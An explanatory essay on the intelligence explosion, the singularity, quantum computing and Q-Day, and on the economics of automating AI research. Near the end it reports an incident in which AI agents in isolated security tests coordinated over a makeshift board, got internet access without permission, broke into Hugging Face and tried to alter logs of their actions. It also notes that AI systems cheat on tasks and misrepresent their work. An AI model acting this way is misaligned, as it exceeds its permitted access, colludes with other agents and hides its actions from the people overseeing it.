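# Social risks expected from an intelligence explosion and from quantum computing

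## What an intelligence explosion, a singularity and Q-Day are

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from AI systems doing AI research. A technological singularity is a point after which technology changes too fast, or becomes too strange, for people to predict what comes next. The word "singularity" has several senses, and some writers use it to mean an intelligence explosion. Q-Day is the day a quantum computer can break RSA or elliptic-curve encryption in practice. These are the two older methods that let strangers communicate securely over the internet. A quantum computer calculates with the quantum states of tiny physical systems, such as single ions.

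An intelligence explosion and Q-Day are different kinds of event, although many writers expect both to disrupt society and popular accounts often conflate them. An intelligence explosion is a disputed forecast about the whole economy, and even people who expect one disagree about its mechanism and speed. Q-Day threatens one part of computer security. Mathematicians have known since 1994 how the attack would work and have already designed replacements for the encryption at risk, but installing them everywhere is slow.

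### Where the idea of a singularity comes from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a mathematician, about how technology kept accelerating and changing the way people live. He wrote that this gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The sentence summarizes the conversation without quoting von Neumann, and it does not refer to thinking machines.

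In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) considered a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could, and the better machine could do the same again. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The quotation site organism.earth reproduces the sentence without that condition, which makes Good sound more optimistic than he was. The site also quotes his expectation that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way".

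Good wrongly thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000. His expectation that the first one would use "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up better, since today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

His threshold is very high, since the machine must beat everyone at everything intellectual. More recent definitions require only that AI does the work of improving AI well enough for each round of progress to speed up the next. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* classifies explosions by how much of the supply chain AI has to improve before progress accelerates: software alone, software and chip technology, or both of these plus chip manufacturing. A machine could start a software explosion while being very bad at poetry or law.

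Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made the word the name of an event. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, wrote the essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He defined the Singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", brought about by the creation of minds with greater than human intelligence. He saw four ways this could happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks of computers and their users might "wake up", people might join themselves so closely to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman minds essential to the Singularity. Without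 them, he wrote, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which put the event at around 2045. He kept that date in his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*. By the Singularity he means people merging with AI, when tiny devices connect the brain to remote computers and multiply its power millions of times. He uses the word as a metaphor for a shift that is hard to grasp with our present intelligence, and says that rates of change will not become infinite. He expects people to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt.

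Kurzweil bases the date on a chart of how much computing one dollar buys, which shows roughly steady exponential growth from 1939 to 2023. After inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote as it had in 2005. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he also stood by 2029 as the date for a computer that can do anything a human can. Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* objects that this assumes a new technology will always be ready when the old one reaches its limits, and that intelligence is something a computer can compute. The first assumption has held so far, since the growth continued from relays to transistors to integrated circuits, but that doesn't guarantee it will hold again. Even if the growth continues, the prediction that human minds will merge with computers needs a separate argument, because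 the chart only measures the price of computing.

### Three senses of the word

These usages had become so confused that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wrote an essay to distinguish them (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2007). He identified three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a stronger one.

*Accelerating change* is the view that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In its strong form, the view is that this change follows smooth curves, which lets forecasters date future inventions with fair precision. Kurzweil is the leading advocate.

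*The event horizon* is Vinge's sense of "singularity". Humans have always been the smartest beings on the planet, and a world with smarter ones would differ in kind from any before it. The strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being equally smart.

The *intelligence explosion*, in Good's sense, is a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that improves intelligence. In its strong form, the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

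Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, makes a prediction that the strong event horizon claim rules out. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace after faster minds take over the research, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim. Both objections apply to Kurzweil's timetable, because he expects machines to match humans in 2029 and then uses the same curve to predict the following sixteen years.

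Any of the three can also hold without the other two. Computing could keep getting cheaper at a steady exponential rate for decades without producing a mind that outthinks people, which would be accelerating change with no horizon and no explosion. There could be a horizon alone if biologists found a way to raise a few children far more intelligent than anyone now alive, but the method worked only once and could not be pushed further. The rest of us might be unable to guess what those people would do, even though technology had not been speeding up and there was no feedback loop. An explosion alone is harder to picture but still coherent. After a long period of flat progress, AI research could begin to speed itself up and produce systems that pursue goals people know and can plan around.

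That last case depends on rejecting the strong version of the horizon, which there is good reason to do. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong version with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. You would have to play at its level to know where it would move. But anyone who knew how strong it was could predict that it would usually win. People can therefore have a fair idea of an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it, and there would be little point in discussing the social risks of an intelligence explosion if they couldn't.

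### Three hard cases

In an intelligence explosion, the improved ability feeds back into the process of improvement. This did not happen with AlphaZero, a chess program that the AI company DeepMind built in 2017. AlphaZero started with only the rules, played millions of games against itself and was outplaying one of the strongest existing programs within a day. But it got no better at devising ways to train chess programs, and its training method stayed as DeepMind's engineers had written it, so it meets neither Good's definition nor the looser modern one. It did create a small horizon, because human players could not foresee its moves, but that horizon was limited to chess.

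If AI doubled the speed of research and then stalled, ten years of progress at the old rate would take five, and the rate would stay at its new level. This would be a large change but not an intelligence explosion, because the gain would not produce further gains. In the chain-reaction comparison, if each improvement sets off on average only half of another, one original improvement yields 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to two, and the chain dies out. Vinge described a related outcome in which the Singularity never comes. Hardware grows very powerful and then levels off because nobody can automate the design work needed to improve it further. He thought people would see this as a golden age and also as an end of progress.

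The spread of the internet is the hardest case to classify, because Vinge himself counted it as a possible route to the singularity. He wrote in 1993 that the worldwide network "may run us into the Singularity before anything else", with millions of connected people acting as a sort of combined mind. Kurzweil treats smartphones and social media as signs that the world is on schedule. The internet does fit the idea of accelerating change, and it had a weak feedback loop, because engineers used it to build better networks. But no superhuman mind emerged from it, and people could still make tolerable guesses about the next few years. The internet nevertheless changed how people work, shop, argue and vote, so a technology can transform society without meeting any strict definition of a singularity.

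*Three AI Futures* in Communications of the ACM stretches the word further in that direction, to an "automation singularity" in which uncaring automated systems come to run businesses and governments and people lose control of them. That would not require superhuman intelligence or runaway progress. It may well be worth worrying about, but evidence for it does not support Good's argument.

### What a quantum computer is

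Quantum computers are not simply faster ordinary computers, but they often appear in writing about the singularity, usually because the writer thinks they are. The News International's *What is Q-day?* describes them as solving "any problem very quickly", and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* credits them with "much faster information processing". In academic work, Shababi (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect of Technology*, lists quantum computing among the things that could hasten a singularity, arguing that qubits allow much faster calculation. This error matters for the discussion of Q-Day that follows.

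An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, and a qubit can be in a combination, or superposition, of 0 and 1. A full description of a group of qubits requires a number, called an amplitude, for every possible string of 0s and 1s. Two qubits need four amplitudes, ten need 1,024, and three hundred need more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An operation on the qubits changes all of these amplitudes at once, which is the source of the claim that a quantum computer tries every answer at the same time.

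Measuring the qubits gives only one string of 0s and 1s, picked at random with odds that depend on the amplitudes, and the rest of the information is lost. A machine that tried every answer at once and then measured the result would return one at random, which is no better than guessing. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce each other, as waves do. Researchers know how to do this for a limited set of problems with the right mathematical structure. A quantum computer offers no advantage for word processing, web pages or accounts, and each of its basic operations is slower than an ordinary chip's.

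Shababi cites Google's 2019 experiment, in which the Sycamore processor took 200 seconds to complete a task that Google estimated would take an ordinary computer 10,000 years. IBM immediately disputed that estimate. Google chose the task, sampling the output of random quantum circuits, because it suited the machine, and the task had almost no other use.

Qubits are also fragile. Heat, stray fields and imperfect control all disturb them, and on good current hardware an operation on two qubits fails perhaps once in a thousand tries. A long calculation needs millions or billions of operations, so uncorrected errors would ruin it. Engineers therefore spread the information of one dependable qubit, called a logical qubit, across many physical ones, and keep checking these for errors in a way that does not disturb the stored information. Adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable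 if their error rate is below a certain threshold, but makes it less reliable above that threshold.

A reported number of qubits therefore means little unless it is clear whether they are logical or physical. *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Google estimate that one attack on elliptic-curve keys would need at most 1,200 logical qubits, which would take up to half a million physical ones, or about 400 for each logical qubit. The two current machines it mentions, from Quantinuum and IBM, have 98 and 120 physical qubits. Heffernan's company offers post-quantum software, so he has a commercial interest in the threat.

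### Public-key encryption and Shor's algorithm

In symmetric encryption, two people scramble their messages with a secret key they already share. A shopper and a bank that have never met need a way to share a key while others may be listening. Public-key encryption solves this with a pair of keys, one that the owner publishes and one that the owner keeps private. The same mathematics produces digital signatures, which prove which person or firm sent a message or issued a software update.

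Public-key encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do and, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. In RSA, the owner multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes the product. Multiplying takes an instant, but recovering the two primes from a product of 617 digits, the usual size, is beyond any ordinary computer. Elliptic-curve encryption works similarly with points on a curve. The owner adds a starting point to itself a secret number of times and publishes the resulting point. Nobody has proved that these calculations are hard to reverse, but mathematicians have looked for decades for a fast method that works on ordinary computers and have not found one.

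In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found one for quantum computers. His algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern, and a small example shows how. To factor 15, choose a smaller number that shares no factor with it, say 7, and take the remainders when the powers of 7 are divided by 15. They run 7, 4, 13, 1, then 7, 4, 13, 1 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Halve that period and raise 7 to the power of two, which gives 49. The numbers on either side of it are 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, and those are the factors. (Some starting numbers fail, and one then picks another.)

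An ordinary computer can do every step of this quickly except finding the period, which is infeasible for a 617-digit number. The quantum computer does only that step. It puts a huge range of powers into superposition, computes all their remainders, which form a repeating pattern, and then uses interference to cancel the amplitudes except at values that reveal the period. A variant of this method finds the secret number in elliptic-curve encryption. Longer keys are a poor defence because the work of the attack grows slowly with key length. Doubling the length makes the simplest version of the attack roughly eight times harder.

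Grover's algorithm, which the computer scientist Lov Grover published in 1996, shows how much less a quantum computer gains when there is no pattern to exploit. It searches an unordered list, such as all the possible keys of a symmetric cipher, in a number of steps equal to about the square root of the list's length. A trillion possibilities take about a million steps. A 128-bit key has 2 to the power of 128 possible values, so finding it takes about 2 to the power of 64 steps, which have to run largely one after another. At a million steps a second, that would take something like half a million years. Moving to 256-bit keys restores the full margin. Grover's algorithm therefore does not break symmetric encryption, whereas Shor's algorithm breaks RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

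### What counts as Q-Day

ExecutiveBiz's *How to Prepare Your Organization for Q-Day* (2026) defines Q-Day too broadly, as the moment a quantum computer can break "current encryption standards", but then correctly names RSA and elliptic curves as what would fail. The definition also needs the words "in practice", because a machine that can only factor numbers as small as 15 is no threat to encryption. Even then the threshold is blurred, because on slow hardware Q-Day would arrive for some keys well before others. Heffernan reports an estimate by IonQ, a maker of quantum computers, for a machine that would need 25.7 days for each attempt on an elliptic-curve key. Such a machine would endanger a key that guards a fortune or signs a government's software for years, but it would be of little use against a shopper's connection to a bank, which uses a fresh key each time.

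A quantum computer could also become useful long before then. Chemists want one because the electrons in a molecule are quantum systems, and an exact description of them doubles in size with each additional place an electron can occupy. An ordinary computer runs out of memory at around fifty such places, while a quantum computer needs roughly one qubit for each. Chemists might therefore learn something new from a machine with a hundred or so very reliable qubits, far short of the thousand or more that current attacks on keys need. Some quantum devices can only imitate a particular kind of material and cannot run Shor's algorithm at any size. The gap is narrower for the hardest problems, since the molecules that industry most wants to model seem to need large error-corrected machines too. A first useful result in chemistry would be evidence only of progress towards Q-Day.

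The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which means encryption and signatures that run on ordinary computers and rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. The United States published its first standards for it in 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. These methods have not been proven secure. As with RSA, people trust them because experts have tried and failed to break them. According to CBS News, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, announced a method that quantum computers could use even against post-quantum encryption, though a group that assesses such research regards the threat as largely hypothetical for now.

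New encryption can't protect messages that someone has already copied. Spies can store encrypted data today and read it once a capable quantum computer exists. This is called "harvest now, decrypt later", and the US National Security Agency says that adversaries are already doing it. For this reason, a physicist quoted in *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?* (Caballar, 2026) places Q-Day "in a sense, in the past". That description confuses the theft, which may already have happened, with the reading, which has to wait for the machine.

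### What makes a risk social

A social risk is a risk of harm to how people work, share wealth, govern themselves and stay safe. Social risks are only some of the risks people fear from advanced AI. Vinge, for instance, thought the Singularity could result in the physical extinction of the human race, but a society can suffer badly from any of the social harms without coming near extinction.

An intelligence explosion could plausibly do harm in all four areas, since it would change what human labour is worth and who holds power. Q-Day would mainly affect safety, and trust as a result. ExecutiveBiz cites the security company Palo Alto Networks, which does not expect the internet to collapse on Q-Day but says the systems that verify identities online would need to be replaced immediately.

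## Why an intelligence explosion is expected to be a turning point for society

Faster AI research would not by itself change how most people live. Writers who expect an intelligence explosion to be a turning point for society reach that conclusion through five claims:

1. AI will take over most or all of the work of AI research.
2. Better AI will then speed up that research enough for the acceleration to keep itself going.
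3. Faster progress in AI will speed up technology in general.
4. Governments, laws and other institutions will adapt more slowly than technology changes.
5. Some choices that people make during the change will be hard to reverse, and people cannot leave them to more capable AI later.

The listed claims depend on one another less than they may seem to. AI could greatly speed up science without self-sustaining feedback, because companies keep building more computers to run it. Institutions could also fail to keep up with something much smaller than an intelligence explosion, as they arguably did with social media.

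The philosopher David Chalmers gave a shorter argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He held that people will build AI as intelligent as a human, that this will lead within decades to AI more intelligent than any human, and that within further decades there will be AI that exceeds the cleverest person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. Each step holds "absent defeaters", meaning obstacles such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort to prevent it. Like Good, Chalmers set a higher threshold than the newer argument does. His argument ends with the existence of the superhuman machine, while the newer one adds claims about technology, institutions and irreversible choices to reach conclusions about society.

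### AI is taking over AI research

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that build AI, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects their figures. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's AI research and development work that AI completed by itself, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. At OpenAI, AI systems now routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days, according to a summary of the paper by GovAI, the research centre where Chan works. The companies reported these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had done the work.

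Observers disagree about what such figures mean. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts two readings. One is that the feedback loop Good described has begun. The other is that researchers have adopted a better tool, as accountants did when they moved from paper to digital spreadsheets.

Suppose a research project has ten equally long steps and AI makes nine of them instant. The tenth still takes as long as before, so the project runs only ten times as fast. The same reasoning applies to today's figures. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would run only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require half the work to become instant. This makes it unsurprising that Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its own pace of progress even though AI writes most of its code,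 since writing code is only part of the work.

The tenth step may not remain a bottleneck, because people whose other tasks are automated can move to it and companies have a strong incentive to automate it too. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the bottlenecks. They also acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would slow progress.

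Current AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 failed some debugging problems from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. Still, AI research suits automation unusually well because nearly all of it happens on computers, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies hold detailed records of how their staff work. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but the company's own *When AI builds itself* is more guarded. It describes AI that designs its own successor as "not inevitable", though it says this could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

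### The feedback could keep itself going

If AI takes over the research, whether progress then accelerates depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI amounts to a larger research workforce, which speeds progress up, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, which slows it down.

Economists have a standard way to write this. Let A be the level of AI software, for instance how much useful work it gets out of a given computer, and let E be the research effort. Then A rises at a rate of

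A^(1−β) × E^λ

λ (lambda) measures how much a larger workforce helps. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress; below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E makes the percentage growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, where growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

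Take β = 1 and suppose the first doubling of A takes four months.

| | λ = 1.2 (r = 1.2) | λ = 1 (r = 1) | λ = 0.7 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | the same | 1.23 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 5 weeks | 4 months | 26 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 23 months | 40 months | 10 years |

A modest difference in λ determines whether a thousandfold gain takes under two years or a decade. At λ = 1.2, doubling times also shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 31 months. No real process can do that, so the model must stop applying at some point before then. The dispute is over how far it can be trusted before it fails.

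#### Is r above 1?

Dan Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argued from past rates of software improvement that r may well be above 1. Chan and colleagues rely on later estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three branches of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The uncertainty is wide, and the 90% range includes values below 1 in two of the branches. Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half, so advances that take a year at today's pace would take five weeks.

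There are two reasons to be wary of that result. With these numbers, the model reaches infinity, which everyone agrees is impossible, at about 19 months, only two months after the tenfold speed-up. The forecast therefore depends on the stretch of the curve where the model is least reliable. λ is also suspiciously high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, when the usual assumption is less than twice as fast. A likely cause, which Chan and colleagues point out themselves, is that the number of researchers and computing power grew together over the years in the data, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Other errors could have the opposite effect, since most estimates ignore improvements that developers make to a model after its main training.

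Computing power could also limit progress more directly, because researchers need it to run experiments. If those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, software improvements alone cannot produce an explosion, according to the limited data available. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments must grow this way. It is also unclear how much a shortage of training data would slow progress. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress beyond 2028, but models can now learn a good deal in mathematics and coding by checking their own attempts.

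*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an answer for the present. It treats AI progress as a network of loops and multiplies together the strength of each link. For example, if AI that is 10% better adds 5% to effective research effort, and 5% more effort improves AI by 3%, then a 10% improvement leads to only a further 3%, and the effect dies away over successive rounds. The paper's rough calculation from existing data is that today's loops are too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. Two of these economists, writing for METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, complained that people define "recursive self-improvement" very differently. Cunningham and colleagues use a demanding definition, under which progress must keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power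 from outside. AI could already be making research faster without meeting that standard.

#### Objections to the model itself

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, accepts that progress may accelerate but doubts that it could shoot up towards infinity. If each round, from a new system to the successor it builds, takes at least three months, there can be only four rounds in a year, and even enormous gains in each round add up to something finite. Growth can shoot up towards infinity only if the length of a round shrinks towards zero. Large training runs can now take three months or more, which is longer than every doubling from the fourth onwards in the worked example with λ = 1.2. Developers could shorten the rounds by improving a model without retraining it from scratch, but no one knows by how much. Ord also found kinds of growth that outrun any steady exponential without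 ever reaching infinity, so a very abrupt change does not require a mathematical singularity.

*Lossy self-improvement*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, expects more friction than an intelligence explosion implies. It says AI models become central to building the next models, but the more computers and AI agents a company uses on a problem, the more they duplicate each other's work. It therefore expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. It still expects changes large enough to destabilise society within a few years.

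In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the principle of proportionality that Chalmers relied on, by which a gain in intelligence brings an equal gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad argues that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence, and that the available evidence points to diminishing returns: good ideas get harder to find, some steps hold up the rest, and physical resources run short. Even exponential growth in computing power tends to produce only linear gains in performance. In chess programs, for example, each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant number of rating points.

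The r model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through the parameter β. The point about linear gains is more serious because A measures efficiency. A thousandfold rise in A means a thousand times as many AI researchers of the same quality, who may contribute far less than a few much better ones. Ord calls this an explosion of labour and regards it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent when that is more useful. Chess also supports his side, since steady rating gains were enough to take programs from losing to good amateurs to beating every human. The largest gap in the argument is still how much a thousandfold gain in efficiency would contribute to AI research, and better estimates of r cannot close it.

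### Faster AI research would speed up everything else

Even a very fast software explosion would at first happen inside a few companies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the best-known argument that it would spread. It argues that a decade could bring as much technological progress as the past hundred years.

The two writers start with the supply of research effort. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because running each one gets about ten times cheaper and the computing power for running them grows about 2.5 times. AI adds little to total research effort while it can do only part of the work. But once AI systems together can do as much research thinking as all human researchers, which the writers think fairly likely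 within two decades, their growth starts to drive most of the growth in total research effort.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow 600-fold over the ten years, or a little under one doubling a year, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find and for duplicated work. In their conservative case, training runs stop growing, there is no software feedback and other trends slow by about 30%. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten million-fold over the decade, which in their model would be enough for more than three hundred years of progress. Because this case does not depend on r, someone who doubts that the software loop can sustain itself could still accept a century of progress in a decade.

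The argument's weak point is that research takes laboratories, materials and time as well as thinking. A drug trial, for example, cannot run faster than the patients' bodies respond. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousand times smaller than the increase in their conservative case. They also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly even if medicine did not. Researchers with almost unlimited thinking time could also design far better experiments and reuse old data.

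The point about averages holds for a count of discoveries but is less convincing for a country's standard of living. A new medicine needs every step from theory to trial to factory, and a century's worth of theorems does not make up for a missing trial. The 10,000-fold allowance is also a guess. Economists have only tested models of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, as Chan and colleagues note, and a ten million-fold increase is far outside that experience.

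In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus used economic data to test whether a singularity, meaning growth that speeds up without limit, was near. Computing gets cheaper very quickly, while most other things do not. If people and firms can easily replace other goods and labour with computing, this will eventually lead to a singularity. If they cannot, computing will become a tiny part of spending, and the slower-improving parts of the economy will limit growth. To see which was happening, Nordhaus checked, for example, whether productivity growth was accelerating and whether a rising share of income was going to the owners of capital. The capital share had risen, but most of the tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

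Nordhaus's data come from before the recent advances in AI, so the tests need repeating with new figures. The tests would also detect a software explosion late, because it could run for months inside one company before it affected any national statistic. Nordhaus did establish that decades of falling computing prices had not produced explosive growth by the time his data ended. This is evidence against predictions, like Kurzweil's, that are based on the price of computing. It is weaker evidence against the claim that AI could replace researchers, which earlier computers could not do.

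MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an industrial explosion to follow an intelligence explosion, with robots building more factories and robots. This would require cheap, dexterous machines, and they compare the general dexterity of today's robots to that of a very drunk person.

### Institutions would fall behind

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the rest of society would not speed up to match. They illustrate this by imagining the last century happening at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project would begin in October 1926, and the bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the talks, later wrote that with only a day to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

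The danger of an intelligence explosion comes from technology speeding up much more than human thought and conversation. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to technology advancing at its normal speed while every person is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Elections would still be held on their usual dates, and treaties would still take years to negotiate. Officials would also lag in their use of AI. In 2025, civil servants in sensitive American or British posts could not easily use the best models available to the public.

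Some defences are also slower than the threats they counter. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and inject it into each person. Institutions can hurry in an emergency. Britain began giving people a Covid vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But it took many more months to reach most of the population, and it was working on one problem that everybody had already noticed.

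The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, and that institutions will have time to adjust because their own slowness in adopting AI will delay its effects. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the building of products and from their adoption, which can go only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners rebuilt them around the electric motor, which took decades. Hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm adopt new software slowly for good reason.

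The argument is a good one for effects that depend on willing customers, and it explains why impressive test results have so often been followed by modest changes in productivity. But AI companies and attackers do not need approval from an institution such as a hospital board. AI companies use their new systems internally at once, which is how Anthropic's share of autonomous work could go from 1% to 26% in five months. Slow adoption therefore protects least against the harms that would arrive first, including cyberattacks and the misuse of power by those who control the most advanced systems. It protects workers much more, since employers are among the slow adopters.

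AI might also help institutions think faster. Chan and colleagues accept that it could speed up safety research and responses to risks. In cyber security, where attackers and defenders both work on computers, they think the two sides may keep pace with each other.

### Some choices cannot wait for better AI

A natural response is to concentrate on making very capable AI safe, on the grounds that nothing else will matter if this fails and that safe AI could be asked to solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with this reasoning in many cases. They see little point in people searching for drugs that AI will find much faster, and they would leave most worries about advanced nanotechnology until later.

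Waiting for more capable AI may not work for some problems, because they arise before the AI that could solve them. A group that seized a government with the help of moderately capable AI would also control any more capable AI that came later, so nobody else could use it to undo the seizure. Some opportunities also disappear early. Before anyone knows which country will lead, the United States and China could each gain from a promise to share power and benefits, because a cautious government would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the outcome to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one country has won, it has no reason to make that promise. Early choices also determine who will be in office later and how AI advisers will behave towards the people they advise.

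Space settlement may sound remote, but it is one of their examples of how an outcome could become permanent. They argue that a star system would be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settled one first might hold it indefinitely. They propose a temporary agreement not to launch settlement probes until people have thought the matter through. This requires few assumptions because it only keeps the choice open.

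The claim that mistakes made during an intelligence explosion would be permanent has less evidence behind it than the rest of the argument. People have reversed many arrangements that once looked permanent, including empires and slavery, though often after generations of suffering. But the argument only requires that some mistakes would be very hard to undo, which is easier to believe. Acting early also carries a risk that discussions of this argument tend to leave out. Rules written before anyone understands a technology can be hard to change, and a premature treaty could entrench a bad guess. Precautions that allow more time or widen access are therefore safer than detailed laws on subjects such as the rights of digital beings, whose capacity for experience nobody can yet measure.

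### The September 2026 paper by 22 authors

Chan and colleagues brought most of these claims together in a paper aimed at governments. It came out on 28 September 2026, according to Olson's *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026), on the news site Axios. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Microsoft and a co-founder of Anthropic. The last three signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report. Davidson and Eth are also authors, so the paper does not independently support their earlier work on r. The signatories from AI companies can see evidence that outsiders cannot, but they also work for firms that profit from the belief that AI is about to become enormously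 powerful.

The paper concentrates on software because a new system can start work on its successor almost immediately, while chip factories take years to build. To estimate the size of the automated workforce, it starts with the roughly ten trillion tokens, the small chunks of text that models produce, that OpenAI's computers can generate each day. In one set of research tests, AI used about 500,000 tokens on a task of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work each day, though the paper allows that this could be ten times too high or too low. A few thousand people do this research at the leading companies now. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models and that all of OpenAI's capacity would be available for research.

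They sort the risks into three classes. In one, capabilities could grow faster than society's ability to steer and adapt, leaving less time to prepare for biological and cyber threats and upheaval in the labour market.

*People could lose oversight and control.* As AI takes over the research, human researchers would have fewer chances to notice faults and would gradually lose the skill to fix them. A flawed system might also pass its flaws to its successors. The paper cites an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete security tests in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident shows that agents can coordinate and leave their intended limits, but not that a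 system could corrupt its successors, for which the paper gives no example.

*Checks on power could erode.* States, firms and branches of government can check one another only while none of them is far more capable than the rest. An intelligence explosion might turn one state's or company's small lead into a decisive advantage, and that prospect alone could tempt rivals to strike first.

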